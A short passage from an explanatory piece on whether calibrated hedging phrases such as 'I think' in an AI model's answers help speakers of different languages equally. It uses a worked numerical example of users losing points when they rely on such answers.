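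Both studies used small samples, and Rathi and colleagues used models from 2024, but together the studies make it unlikely that calibrated confidence helps all users equally. Suppose an assistant says "I think" before answers in two languages, and those answers are right 60% of the time in each. With the usual payoffs, a user who relies on such an answer loses 0.6 points on average. If readers of one language rely on 30 of 100 such answers and readers of the other rely on 60, the first group loses 18 points and the second loses 36, even though the assistant is perfectly calibrated for both. To make the warning work equally well, a developer would have to test phrases with speakers of each language and choose them based on how people act on them.
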